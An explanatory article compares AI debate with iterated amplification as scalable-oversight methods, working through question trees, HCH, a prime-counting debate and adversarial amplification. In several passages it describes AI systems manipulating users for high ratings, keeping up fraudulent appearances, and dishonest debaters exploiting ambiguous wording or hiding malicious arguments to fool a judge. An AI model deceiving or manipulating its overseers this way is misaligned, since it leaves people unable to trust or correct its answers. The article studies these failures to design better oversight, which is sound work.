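# How AI debate relates to iterated amplification and recursive decomposition

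## What are debate and iterated amplification, and what problem do they share?

Debate and iterated amplification are methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. They belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer, usually a person, can supervise AI systems on such tasks. Researchers at OpenAI published both methods in 2018. In iterated amplification (amplification for short), a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give that answer directly. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, and each learns to win. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, counted both among the major contenders for building advanced AI safely with current machine-learning techniques.

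### The missing training signal

To learn a task, a machine-learning system needs a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. For some tasks, a program can compute this signal, such as the score in a game of Go. For many others, a person has to supply it, either by demonstrating the task for the system to copy or by rating what the system does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where a person can do neither, such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system and securing a large computer network. Nobody can understand enough of such a task to judge whether a given decision was good. In principle, people could wait for the results, but new data on the long-term health of a transit system would take about ten years to arrive.

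When a task is too hard for people to judge, one option is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ratings from an overwhelmed judge have the same weakness. If the model keeps training on them, it learns to look good to someone who can no longer see the flaws. A graph in the Future of Life Institute's slides *Iterated Amplification and Debate* compares the reward a person predicts with the actual reward, and marks human level as the point where the trouble starts.

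Amplification and debate are both based on the hope that a person who cannot judge a whole task can still judge small pieces of it, and that models can help the person get from the whole to the pieces.

### Question trees

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person with this task could ask what attacks threaten the servers, what attacks threaten the routers, and how the two might interact. Each question can be split further, eventually into ones a person can answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

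This kind of structure is a question tree. The original question is at the root, the subquestions that would settle it are below, and the leaves are the questions a person can answer directly. The branching factor is the number of subquestions under each question (three at the top of the network example), and the depth is the number of levels from root to leaf.

A tree also needs aggregation, a rule for combining the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them. Sometimes the rule is trivial. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of 351 × 5019, where a worker can ask one helper for 300 × 5019, ask others for the rest, and add up the replies. Comparing two transit plans is harder, because whoever combines the answers about usefulness, cost and risk has to decide how many extra minutes of waiting a cheaper system is worth. Value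 judgements can also appear at the leaves. In the Future of Life Institute slides, one leaf under a question about dividing public health resources is the judgement that saving 20 minutes of someone's life is better than saving 10, all else being equal.

### How amplification trains a model

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X. H and several copies of X form a larger system, which they write Amplify^H(X). To answer a question Q, H poses a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. After seeing A₁, H poses Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, k. H then writes the final answer A. The transcript of the exchange is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).

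Training runs four processes at once:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's part, meaning which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X still answering the subquestions, works through many more sampled questions. The system stores each question with its answer.
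4. X learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to go from the question straight to the stored answer.

In the last step, distillation, one model learns to give directly the answer that took a person, or the stand-in model H′, and several model copies to produce. H′ saves human time. It has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. But it needs constant retraining, because the subanswers H responds to change as X improves.

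At first X answers at random and can't help H, so X can learn only from questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X. X then learns to answer the harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues used toy tasks in which a hand-written algorithm played the role of H. In one task, the question is where item x ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items has run 32 times. H asks X where x is after 16 shuffles and gets the answer y. H then asks X where y would be after 16 more and gives the reply as its answer. X then trains to answer the 32-shuffle question directly.

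Each training question in this example is decomposed only once. X answers the subquestions from what it already knows about 16 shuffles, so nobody writes out the full tree from 32 shuffles down to one. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as an artifact of training, and they expect that the finished X will generally not mirror it when it answers. X may well have found a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it all at once. It also means that a user who receives an answer from the finished model does not receive a tree of subanswers to check it against.

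Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a slow search over possible moves improves on a network's first guess and the network then learns to imitate the search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, amplification has no outside score, and its only standard for a good answer is how H chooses to split questions and weigh the replies.

The loop keeps improving X only if two conditions hold. First, H working with several copies of X must do better than X alone, though even a 10% improvement provides a useful signal. Second, the training questions must cover every subquestion H might ask, or H will rely on X for answers it never learned to give. Supervised learning is the simplest choice for distillation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications X would learn by maximising a reward from Amplify^H(X) instead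 of copying its answers.

### HCH, the limit of amplification

If distillation lost nothing, X would answer as H would with access to X, which answers as H would with access to X, and so on without end. Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, Zhu (2018) describes HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and get answers back instantly.

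In weak HCH the copies exchange only short messages. In strong HCH a message may also contain pointers, which are references to larger stored text that a copy can open piece by piece or pass along unread. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which no single worker could even receive without pointers. According to Zhu, most people use "HCH" for the weak form, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

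HCH describes the answers that amplification aims at, but it is a poor description of the models that amplification produces. Zhu stresses that no agent at any stage of training thinks like an HCH. How close a trained model can come to HCH's answers depends on how far fast computation can replace slow computation. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* illustrates the gap with chess. An HCH could play perfectly because its copies could divide up every possible line of play. A trained model has to choose its move quickly, and no amount of amplification will fit that entire search inside it.

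### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduces debate through a series of tasks that are increasingly hard to supervise. If a person can do the task, the model can copy the person. If the person can't do the task but can recognize success, as with a simulated robot learning a backflip, the person can judge the model's attempts. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so it would help to have a second system that points out flaws. The alleged flaws may themselves be mistaken, so someone has to point that out too, and continuing this exchange leads to debate.

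The basic game has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

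The judge's instruction might be as plain as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In several examples, Irving and colleagues use a simpler form in which only Alice states and defends an answer, while Bob looks for flaws in it. Human time is limited in debate, as it is in amplification, and the solution is similar. Another model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and decides most of the games. After training, the debate is no longer needed, so the system can stop after the second step and give its answer.

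The rules don't directly reward honesty, so the scheme depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies should usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues hope that training will then settle into an equilibrium (where neither debater can win more often by changing strategy) in which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present the claim about lying as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The claim is more plausible because Alice and Bob, unlike lawyers, choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

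Their everyday example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would be conceding that Bali beat Alaska, and she would lose. The debate follows only the line of argument that both sides think will decide the result, so the judge never hears about Alaska's mild summers or the price of flights.

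Amplification would handle the same question by splitting up the work. H might ask one copy of X for the best destination in one half of a list and another copy for the best in the other. H would then compare the two winners, perhaps after asking further copies about weather, cost and travel documents. X would train on the result until it could name a destination straight away. The passport comes up only if H or a copy H consults raises it, whereas in the debate Alice raises it because it helps her win.

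### A common origin

Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Christiano and Amodei co-authored both proposals, and the debate paper, which came out first, cites the amplification paper as a manuscript in review. The debate paper also matches the parts of the two systems one by one. It argues from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, that the two should have similar power under idealised conditions. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, debate and amplification both aim for the same ideal, a person consulting endless copies of themselves.

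Recursive reward modelling is a third scheme in the same family. As *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* describes it, a person with access to already trained models evaluates an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to reproduce those evaluations, and the agent is trained to score well with the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues consider the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate to be who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion and has no other task, whereas in debate the answer comes from a debater who is already committed to a position on the original question.

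## How do the two schemes use the same tree of questions?

In both amplification and debate, the person sees only a small part of the question tree, but the schemes differ in which parts the person sees and who chooses them. Irving and colleagues compare the two by dividing each system into three modules and matching them up.

### Matching the modules

Irving and colleagues split the job of H′, the stand-in for the human expert, in two, because they want to ask what would happen if one half of it learned in a different way. That gives amplification three modules:

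- The Answerer takes a question Q and returns an answer A. This is the model X.
- The Questioner takes Q and returns subquestions.
- The Checker takes Q, the subquestions and their answers, and returns an answer to Q.

All three learn by supervised learning.

Debate has three modules as well: Alice, Bob and the judge.

| Amplification | Debate | What they share | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
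| Answerer | Alice | Both answer the main question and the questions below it | Alice has to defend her answer against an opponent |
| Checker | Judge | Both apply a person's judgement to small pieces | The Checker writes an answer, while the judge picks a winner |
| Questioner | Bob | Both decide what to look at next | The Questioner copies people's subquestions, while Bob trains to beat Alice |

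The Questioner and Bob are the loosest match. The Questioner learns from subquestions that people wrote, whereas Bob learns by playing, without being shown where to look. As a result, debate has two strong models that train against each other to explain things to a person, while amplification has one strong model that trains with the help of two models standing in for a person. Irving and colleagues call the equivalence "far from exact", but they argue that the two should have similar power in theory because the same class of problems can be defined by games or by recursion.

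### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting all the primes up to some very large number. Counting the primes below 16 illustrates the same idea. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the person can add two small numbers and check whether a single number is prime, but can't do the whole count.

In amplification, the person asks one copy how many primes there are from 0 to 7, asks another about 8 to 15, and adds the replies. Each copy halves its own range and does the same, until a question concerns a single number. From the bottom up, the full tree looks like this:

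| Size of each range | Number of primes in each range, left to right | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 16 primality checks |
| 2 | 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 8 additions |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 additions |
| 8 | 4, 2 | 2 additions |
| 16 | 6 | 1 addition |

The tree has 31 nodes, and each needs one small piece of work, for a total of 16 primality checks and 15 additions. An HCH would do this with 31 copies of the person, each doing one piece.

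In training, as in the shuffle example, the person splits each question only once. For the range from 8 to 15, they might ask X about 8 to 11 and 12 to 15, get the answers 1 and 1, and add them to answer 2. X may generalise well enough to skip many of the 31 questions, but the person still has to supervise training questions from every level of the tree.

Now suppose that two models debate the question, and Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. She has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that count in the same way, and so on. The table shows the true counts, but the judge doesn't see them.

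| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's split | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 0 and 0 | 15 |

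The judge confirms four sums (4 + 3 = 7, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1), then checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. That is five pieces of work instead of 31.

If Alice had claimed six, she could have split it truthfully into 4 and 2, and Bob would have had no false half to pick. If he chose 8 to 15, then 12 to 15, then 12 to 13, and then 13, the judge would find that 13 is prime, as Alice said, and she would win. Every other route also ends at a true statement, so Alice's best strategy is to give the right count at the start.

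In the game that Alice loses, the judge learns only that seven is wrong, not how many primes there are below 16. The right answer comes from training, because Alice loses whenever she claims anything other than six against a Bob who can find the error.

The gap widens quickly with size. A range of 2ⁿ numbers gives a tree with 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, while the debate needs n additions and one primality check. For the numbers below 2²⁰ (a little over a million), the tree has 2,097,151 nodes, while the debate needs 20 additions and one check. This saves work only for the judge. Alice and Bob must be able to count the primes in any range that comes up, so their job is no easier than X's in amplification.

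The example suits both schemes, since anyone can check a sum and nobody disputes what a prime is, but splitting a question in words leaves some room for tricks. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate their rules with a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater disputes the dishonest debater's claim that five of them are in the numbers up to 10, when there are four. The next dispute is over a claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but adding those two primes to a separate count of the primes up to 5 would count 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false.

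A dishonest debater could switch from one meaning to the other depending on the attack. To prevent this, the rules allow cross-examination, in which one side questions a separate copy of the other that hasn't seen the later argument. In the example, the copy says that the range starts above 5, and the claim fails. If it had given the other meaning, the honest debater would have attacked the split. Bob can therefore dispute either a part of Alice's argument or her claim that the parts make up the whole.

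### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

If Alice's total is false, either her two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one half is false. The same is true of each false half below it, so if all the sums are right, a chain of false claims runs from the total down to a false claim about a single number. Bob's task is to follow that chain. If he is good at this and still ends at a true claim, Alice's total is correct.

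The judge therefore learns about the parts of the tree that nobody showed them, but only because a debater chose the path. The judge would learn much less from a randomly chosen true leaf. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving stresses that the path isn't arbitrary, because a debater picks the one that causes the most trouble for the argument. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, makes the same argument from the losing side. The critic could have attacked any step, so if it failed at the one it chose, it could not have done better elsewhere.

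All of this assumes that Bob can tell which half has the false count. If he can't, he might pick the range from 0 to 7 in the first round, where Alice's count of four is right. Alice can then tell the truth from that point on. She splits four into 2 and 2, and a few moves later the judge confirms that 7 is prime. Alice wins with a wrong total of seven, although the judge made no mistake and every sum was correct.

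Irving gives a similar example in the Future of Life Institute interview. A debater says there are no black swans, and argues that the opponent would point to one if it existed. If exactly one black swan exists and the opponent is too weak to find it, the debater wins with a false claim.

Alice needs the same ability. If she knows that there are six primes but not where they are, she may wrongly split them into 3 and 3, and Bob will beat her even though her answer was right. Trusting one path therefore depends on both players knowing the tree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state this assumption in slides from 2024, where two debaters understand the full tree of relevant information and the human verifies one path down it. The players must also be close in strength, since an Alice who is much stronger than Bob could tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues would make them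 equally capable by having one model play both sides.

The judge also has to follow some unusual rules, two of which Harth lists. A debater who changes the subject when challenged loses at once, as in the vacation example. Whoever is right about the last subquestion wins the whole debate, whatever else the two debaters said. This may seem strange to people who know competitive debating, where a speaker loses points for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues need one flaw to be enough to lose the debate, because otherwise a single line of argument could not decide it. They worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one weak one may still believe the moving one after Bob has shown that the weak one was misleading.

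Irving says that amplification's answer, by contrast, can be trusted if all the subanswers are correct. Because no opponent searches for a bad subanswer, amplification relies on X having learned to answer the subquestions well, and on a person, or a model copying a person, having thought to ask the right ones.

### Debate as a search of the HCH tree

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described debate in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan as a different way to interact with the tree of an HCH. Amplification imitates larger and larger parts of the tree. In debate, two models already represent the tree internally. One proposes an answer, and the other searches the tree behind it for a flawed leaf. A person needs to see only the path of that search. In her account, the two schemes aim at the same answers, and debate is an efficient way to get information about the tree without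 building it.

Barnes adds that a single transcript is good evidence only if the opposing debater raises the relevant criticisms. Someone who ran one debate between untrained models would have no particular reason to believe the winner. In her view, the debates are meant to provide the right training signal, so that a model trained for long enough gives correct answers.

Harth describes the two schemes as slicing the tree differently. A training step in amplification takes a local slice, meaning one question and the subquestions directly below it, while a debate takes a vertical slice that runs to the bottom. In the prime example, the question about 8 to 15 with its two halves is a local slice, and the route from 0–15 down to the number 15 is a vertical one. Vertical slices are short early in training, when the questions are easy, and grow longer as the models improve, but their length grows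 only with the logarithm of the size of the tree.

The vertical slice also makes debate easier to study with people. Barnes says researchers need 30 different people to act out an HCH tree with 30 nodes, because nobody in the tree is supposed to know the whole context. A debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge.

Filan asked whether the tree in a debate is the tree of all the claims and replies that the two sides could make. Barnes said that it is, but distinguished two trees. The argument tree contains the claims that support one answer, and it closely resembles the tree of an HCH. The game tree contains every move that either debater could make at every point. For the claim that there are six primes below 16, the argument tree has the 31 nodes in the first table above. The game tree is far larger because it also includes each wrong total that Alice might open with and each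 false way of splitting it. The judge sees one path through the game tree. If Alice and Bob play well, that path also runs through the argument tree behind Alice's answer, which is why the path can stand in for an HCH.

### Which differences are essential?

Irving and colleagues name several differences between the schemes and say that designers can adjust all of them in either direction. Some are much easier to adjust than others.

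In amplification, the person or H′ proposes the subquestions. In debate, Alice says what the parts are, Bob says which part to examine, and the judge has to decide at most whether the split is valid. Irving and colleagues could bring amplification closer to debate by training the Questioner as an opponent, to help the Checker expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies. The Questioner would then play Bob's role and, like him, could find a revealing question that a person would miss. A smaller change is for H to ask X, "What subquestion should I ask next?" X can learn to answer this like any other question. So neither scheme requires a person or a debater to do the splitting.

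**Supervised learning or reinforcement learning.** Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to need the reward-based version of amplification. Christiano's default design for it is very close to debate:

1. X samples two answers to a question.
2. H decides which answer is better, and can ask copies of X subquestions to help with the decision.
3. X learns to produce the answers that H is most likely to mark as better.

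Suppose X gives two answers, 7 and 6, for the number of primes below 16. H asks how many primes are in each half of the range, gets 4 and 2, and marks 6 as the better answer. H now chooses between two answers instead of writing one, as a debate judge does. This removes the difference between the Checker and the judge.

Christiano prefers a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning for long-term use, partly because copying an expert exactly is often harder than doing the expert's task. An inexact copy may lose whatever made the original useful. For example, a robot that almost reproduces the movement of picking up a glass may well miss the glass.

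Supervised amplification can also reproduce reinforcement learning. H asks X to solve a task twice, asks for one random candidate as well, has all three evaluated and keeps the best. Christiano considers this decomposition dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, since it may introduce optimisation for the wrong goal. Supervised learning alone therefore doesn't make amplification safe, and neither Christiano nor Irving wanted to rely heavily on amplification being less adversarial than debate. Debate can also move towards supervised learning if the debaters train partly on statements that people wrote.

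*Synthesizing amplification and debate* combines the two schemes in a debate between two copies of an amplified system, meaning a person with access to the model. The model receives a reward when its side wins, and a supervised loss also trains it to match the amplified system's answers. After each argument, the amplified system decides whether the debate already has a sufficient answer. If the debate always stops after the first argument, the procedure is ordinary amplification, and the longer it runs, the closer it comes to ordinary debate. The designer can also adjust the relative weight of the two training signals.

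Combining the two schemes may lose the benefits of each. One reader objected that the case for honesty in debate depends on two players at the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, whereas here a person stands between the model and the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model might advise a player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make the player's actual moves balanced, the model should recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time, so its best advice differs from the equilibrium strategy. The proposal's defence is that training should mostly end up as amplification anyway, and that the model and its amplified version should become nearly the same in the limit. This makes the objection less worrying, but it gives up some of what debate was meant to add.

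Amplification gives X a separate target for each question, while debate gives one verdict for the whole transcript. If X answers 3 for the range from 8 to 15, the person's answer of 2 corrects only that answer. When Alice loses the game about the primes, the verdict penalizes her equally for her false claim that 15 is prime and her correct claim that there are four primes from 0 to 7. A learning algorithm needs many games to identify which statements caused the losses. Christiano's reinforcement-learning version of amplification still gives feedback on each question separately, so this difference remains even when both schemes use reinforcement learning.

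Amplification uses independent copies to answer subquestions, while a debater gives subanswers that support an answer it has already committed to. For Christiano this is still the main difference when amplification uses reinforcement learning. The copy that answers a subquestion trains as if that subquestion had been the main one. When H asks it about the range from 8 to 15, it gains nothing by making its answer fit somebody's total for the range from 0 to 15, so its best reply is 2. Alice says 3 because her total of seven requires it. For this reason, nobody should collect the subanswers from a debate and use them as answers in their own right.

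The difference disappears if Alice plays perfectly, because she then claims six and supports it with the same true subanswers that the independent copies would give. In practice, any model will sometimes open a debate with a wrong answer. The difference then returns, because the debater, unlike an independent copy, has a reason to give subanswers that support the mistake.

Irving and colleagues consider a form of debate without this commitment. A new pair of debaters, Aliceₙ and Bobₙ, speaks at each step, and the judge picks a winner from each pair, so Alice₇ has no motive to defend a lie or mistake by Alice₂. This version also gives feedback at each step, which means it removes two of the differences from amplification.

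The many-player version makes the judge's job harder, however. An amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Judging a statement in the middle of a debate could be difficult for the same reason. Games with many players are also harder to solve than two-player zero-sum games, where self-play has had its most impressive results. If the judge gives every Alice the same score, the many-player version becomes ordinary debate. Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to make two players simulate the many-player version in general.

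## Why let an opponent choose which branch to check?

People don't have time to check a whole tree of questions, so both schemes must choose which ones people check. In an online exchange with Irving about the debate paper, Christiano said the main advantage of debate is that it provides a way to choose which subquestions to train on. Amplification may never reach an error deep in its tree during training, whereas a debater trained to win has an incentive to steer towards it. Christiano added that this advantage had been his main argument for debate in 2015, three years before the debate paper.

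In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving describes reaching the idea by a different route. He imagined a module that explains a model's answers, another that explains the explanations, and so on with no clear end. The success of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, then suggested to him that search and zero-sum games were powerful training tools. If each module looks for flaws in the previous one's output, the endless series becomes a game between two players.

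### How training can miss an error

Christiano and colleagues draw training questions from a distribution that the designer chooses. H splits each sampled question only once, so H sees X's subanswers but doesn't check them. X therefore gets a correction on a subquestion only if training also samples that subquestion, or a similar enough one, as a question in its own right.

A tree with a branching factor of 10 and a depth of 6 has one million leaves. Suppose the root question is whether anyone has broken into a computer network, and each leaf concerns one line of a log file. X is right about every line except one that records a break-in, which it reports as harmless. One level up, H asks about ten lines, including this one, is told that each is harmless, and concludes that all ten are. X learns that answer. The same thing happens at each higher level, until X has learned to answer that the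 network is secure. H combined the answers correctly every time and saw nothing that looked wrong.

Someone who checks this tree by following random paths picks one of ten branches at each of six levels, so each path has a (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, chance of reaching the bad leaf. An even chance of finding it takes about 693,000 random paths, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million. An opponent who knows where the error is can reach it in a single path by choosing the right branch at each of the six levels.

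An opponent with only partial knowledge still does far better than chance:

| Chance of picking the right branch at each level | Chance of reaching the bad leaf in one debate | Average number of debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a random choice) | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 64 |
| 90% | 53% | about 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

An opponent helps most when errors are rare and a single one can change the root answer. The gap above is this large only because the error is so rare. If X were wrong about 1% of the leaves, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, and correcting X on a few such mistakes might well fix the others. The wrong leaf also has to change the root answer, as a single break-in does. If the question were whether most of the log lines came from inside the company, one wrong leaf would almost never change the answer, and Bob would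 gain nothing by choosing that branch.

The rules also have to make the other debater follow the opponent's choice. In early free-text debates between people, Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater could often ignore a request to focus on one part of the argument, or pretend not to understand it. They therefore moved to explicitly recursive rules, in which each debater lists objections to the other's argument, the other side concedes or contests each one, and the next round covers a single contested objection.

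They had no settled rule for choosing among the contested objections, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. This should hurt the honest debater less than it might seem. If she raises only valid objections and contests only invalid ones, she will be right about whichever one her opponent picks. But she still has to find the flaw, because nobody can choose an objection that she never raised.

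### Depth against branching factor

An opponent can also make the path much shorter. Suppose there are a million vacation destinations, and the judge can reliably say which of any two is better. In a debate of depth two, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge makes a single comparison between them. If any destination is better than Alice's, Bob can name it and win, so Alice can win only by naming the best one.

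With amplification, H can ask one copy of X for the best destination in the first half of the list, ask another for the best in the second half, and compare the two. The same process repeats within each half, so the tree is about 20 levels deep (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) and contains 999,999 comparisons. Splitting into ten parts at each level reduces the depth to six, but then H has to pick the best of ten destinations every time. Irving writes that, in general, the debate can keep a constant depth while the amplification tree's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

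Amplification never has to write out all 999,999 comparisons. But X must learn to name the best destination in lists of every size from two to a million, and a mistake on a short list can cause mistakes on the longer lists that contain it.

Debate can be shallower than recursive decomposition because its branching factor is larger. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving estimates that a person splits a question into perhaps two to ten subquestions, while a debater can reply with any sentence. In his example, two debaters each write a 300-page book on metaethics, and one hides a subtle, malicious argument in the middle. The other can point straight to that passage and say that it makes the book worse than its rival. Halving the book until one page remained would take nine steps. If such attacks work, the best opening move is to write the best book, and a single debate can be enough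 to judge the whole text.

A depth of two is enough only if the judge can compare two answers unaided. Each fact the judge doesn't know can add a step. In the original vacation example, the passport and the expedited service each changed the judge's mind. But the length of the debate depends on how hard the final pair is to compare, not on the number of destinations on the list.

Some questions need longer debates. A single better option refutes a wrong answer to "Which is best?", but no single case refutes a wrong total or average, which is why the debate about the primes below 2²⁰ took 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues point out that even a simple statistic like a mean requires a debate of at least logarithmic depth. For the average height of eight billion people, Alice would have to halve the population about 33 times.

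Irving's remedy is to use randomness. Alice claims that the average height is 1.6 metres, someone picks a person at random, and Alice receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between her claim and that person's height. Her expected penalty is lowest when she claims the true average, so this debate needs only two steps. Irving considered vaguer statistical judgements, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow based on years of weather data, an unsolved problem.

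The short vacation debate also requires Bob to know the whole list of destinations. If he has never heard of the best one, Alice can win by naming the best one he does know. Irving says the case for shallow debates depends heavily on the debaters being very strong, and he counts this as perhaps the biggest point in amplification's favour.

Amplification's supporters have another way to avoid the 20 levels. Irving says that Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought would first ask, "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" A good answer might rule out most of the list by budget or climate before anyone compares two places. Irving worries that the next question may be how to choose a method, and so on. He prefers to use the simplest human reasoning that a task allows, and a debate can start by comparing Bali with Alaska.

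### Subquestions that a person would not ask

So far, we have considered errors that are somewhere in the tree, where the problem is reaching them. But sometimes the tree lacks the branch that would expose an error, and then even checking every leaf would miss it.

In Irving's example, several people who don't want to be racist judge a résumé by splitting the hiring decision into smaller questions. A bias against black-sounding names slightly affects each of their answers. They would see the mistake if someone asked, "Am I deciding this because the person has a white-sounding name?", but nobody thinks to ask. Ordinary amplification works only if the decomposition is complete, and this one leaves out that question, so the answer stays wrong. In debate, the opponent, Bob, can raise the question because it helps him win. The judge only has to recognise that the criticism is good.

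In the exchange with Irving, Wei Dai proposed the more technical example of building a strong cryptosystem, which requires someone to try to break each candidate. It seemed to him that the overseer in supervised amplification might have to be an expert in cryptanalysis to know how to split up the work of breaking a code, while a debate judge would only have to recognise a successful attack.

Christiano disagreed that the overseer would need this expertise, since H can have X attempt several attacks and keep the best. He admitted that for some problems, trying things and seeing what works is the only option. In those cases amplification works like reinforcement learning and has the same dangers, so its users need some way to make the attempts safe. Dai's example therefore shows that amplification may have to become more adversarial to find the attack, not that it is unable to find it.

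Debate and amplification rest on different assumptions about people. According to Irving and colleagues, debate requires that, in front of a human judge, lying be harder than rebutting a lie. Ordinary amplification requires that a lie be harder to keep up than to expose by questioning, and a person has to supply the questions. In the hiring example, the judge in a debate has to see why the question about names matters when Bob asks it, while in amplification a person has to think of the question.

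Neither assumption is safe by default, but amplification's is more demanding. Irving expected people to need a fair amount of training to split questions reliably, and he wasn't confident that training could make their decompositions complete. He suspected debate would be "cognitively kinder" to people because a debater points out the counterarguments for them. Debate still fails if the judge hears the criticism and rejects it, as a judge with the same bias might.

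### Training the Questioner as an opponent

Amplification can have an opponent too if its Questioner (the module that writes subquestions) is trained adversarially, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If the Answerer wrongly says there are seven primes below 16, the Questioner gains by asking about the range from 8 to 15, where the answer is most likely to clash with the total. According to Irving and colleagues, adversarial training removes both the limit set by the human questioner and debate's advantage in depth.

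An earlier sketch by Hubinger, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, works out one version in detail (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the scheme). It adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict how good the main model's answer to any given question is:

1. A person either answers a question directly or writes two subquestions.
2. The adversary scores the main model's answers to both subquestions.
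3. The procedure accepts the better-scoring answer. It sends the other subquestion back to step 1, where a person works on it.
4. The person combines the two answers, or asks two more subquestions.

When an adversary chooses the branch, people follow one path through a 20-level binary tree instead of answering roughly a million leaf questions. Some random noise in the scores makes the procedure occasionally take the other branch, so the adversary also learns about places it thought were fine. A reader suggested sending zero, one or both subquestions to a person, depending on how confident the adversary is.

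The adversary could also be useful after training. If X has learned to answer as its tree would, someone can ask X the subquestions to see the reasoning behind an answer. Unfolding the whole tree takes work in proportion to its size, but the adversary can pick out the parts that probably contain errors.

Unlike Bob, this adversary is trained to make accurate predictions, not to persuade anyone. The proposal thus keeps the adversary's choice of branch, which was Christiano's reason for wanting debate, without the contest over a judge's opinion. However, the adversary can choose only between subquestions that a person has written. It would help with the one bad log line, provided it had learned to recognise lines of that kind, but not with the biased hiring decision, where the revealing question isn't in the tree. To solve that problem, the adversary must write questions as well as rank them,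 as Irving and colleagues suggest.

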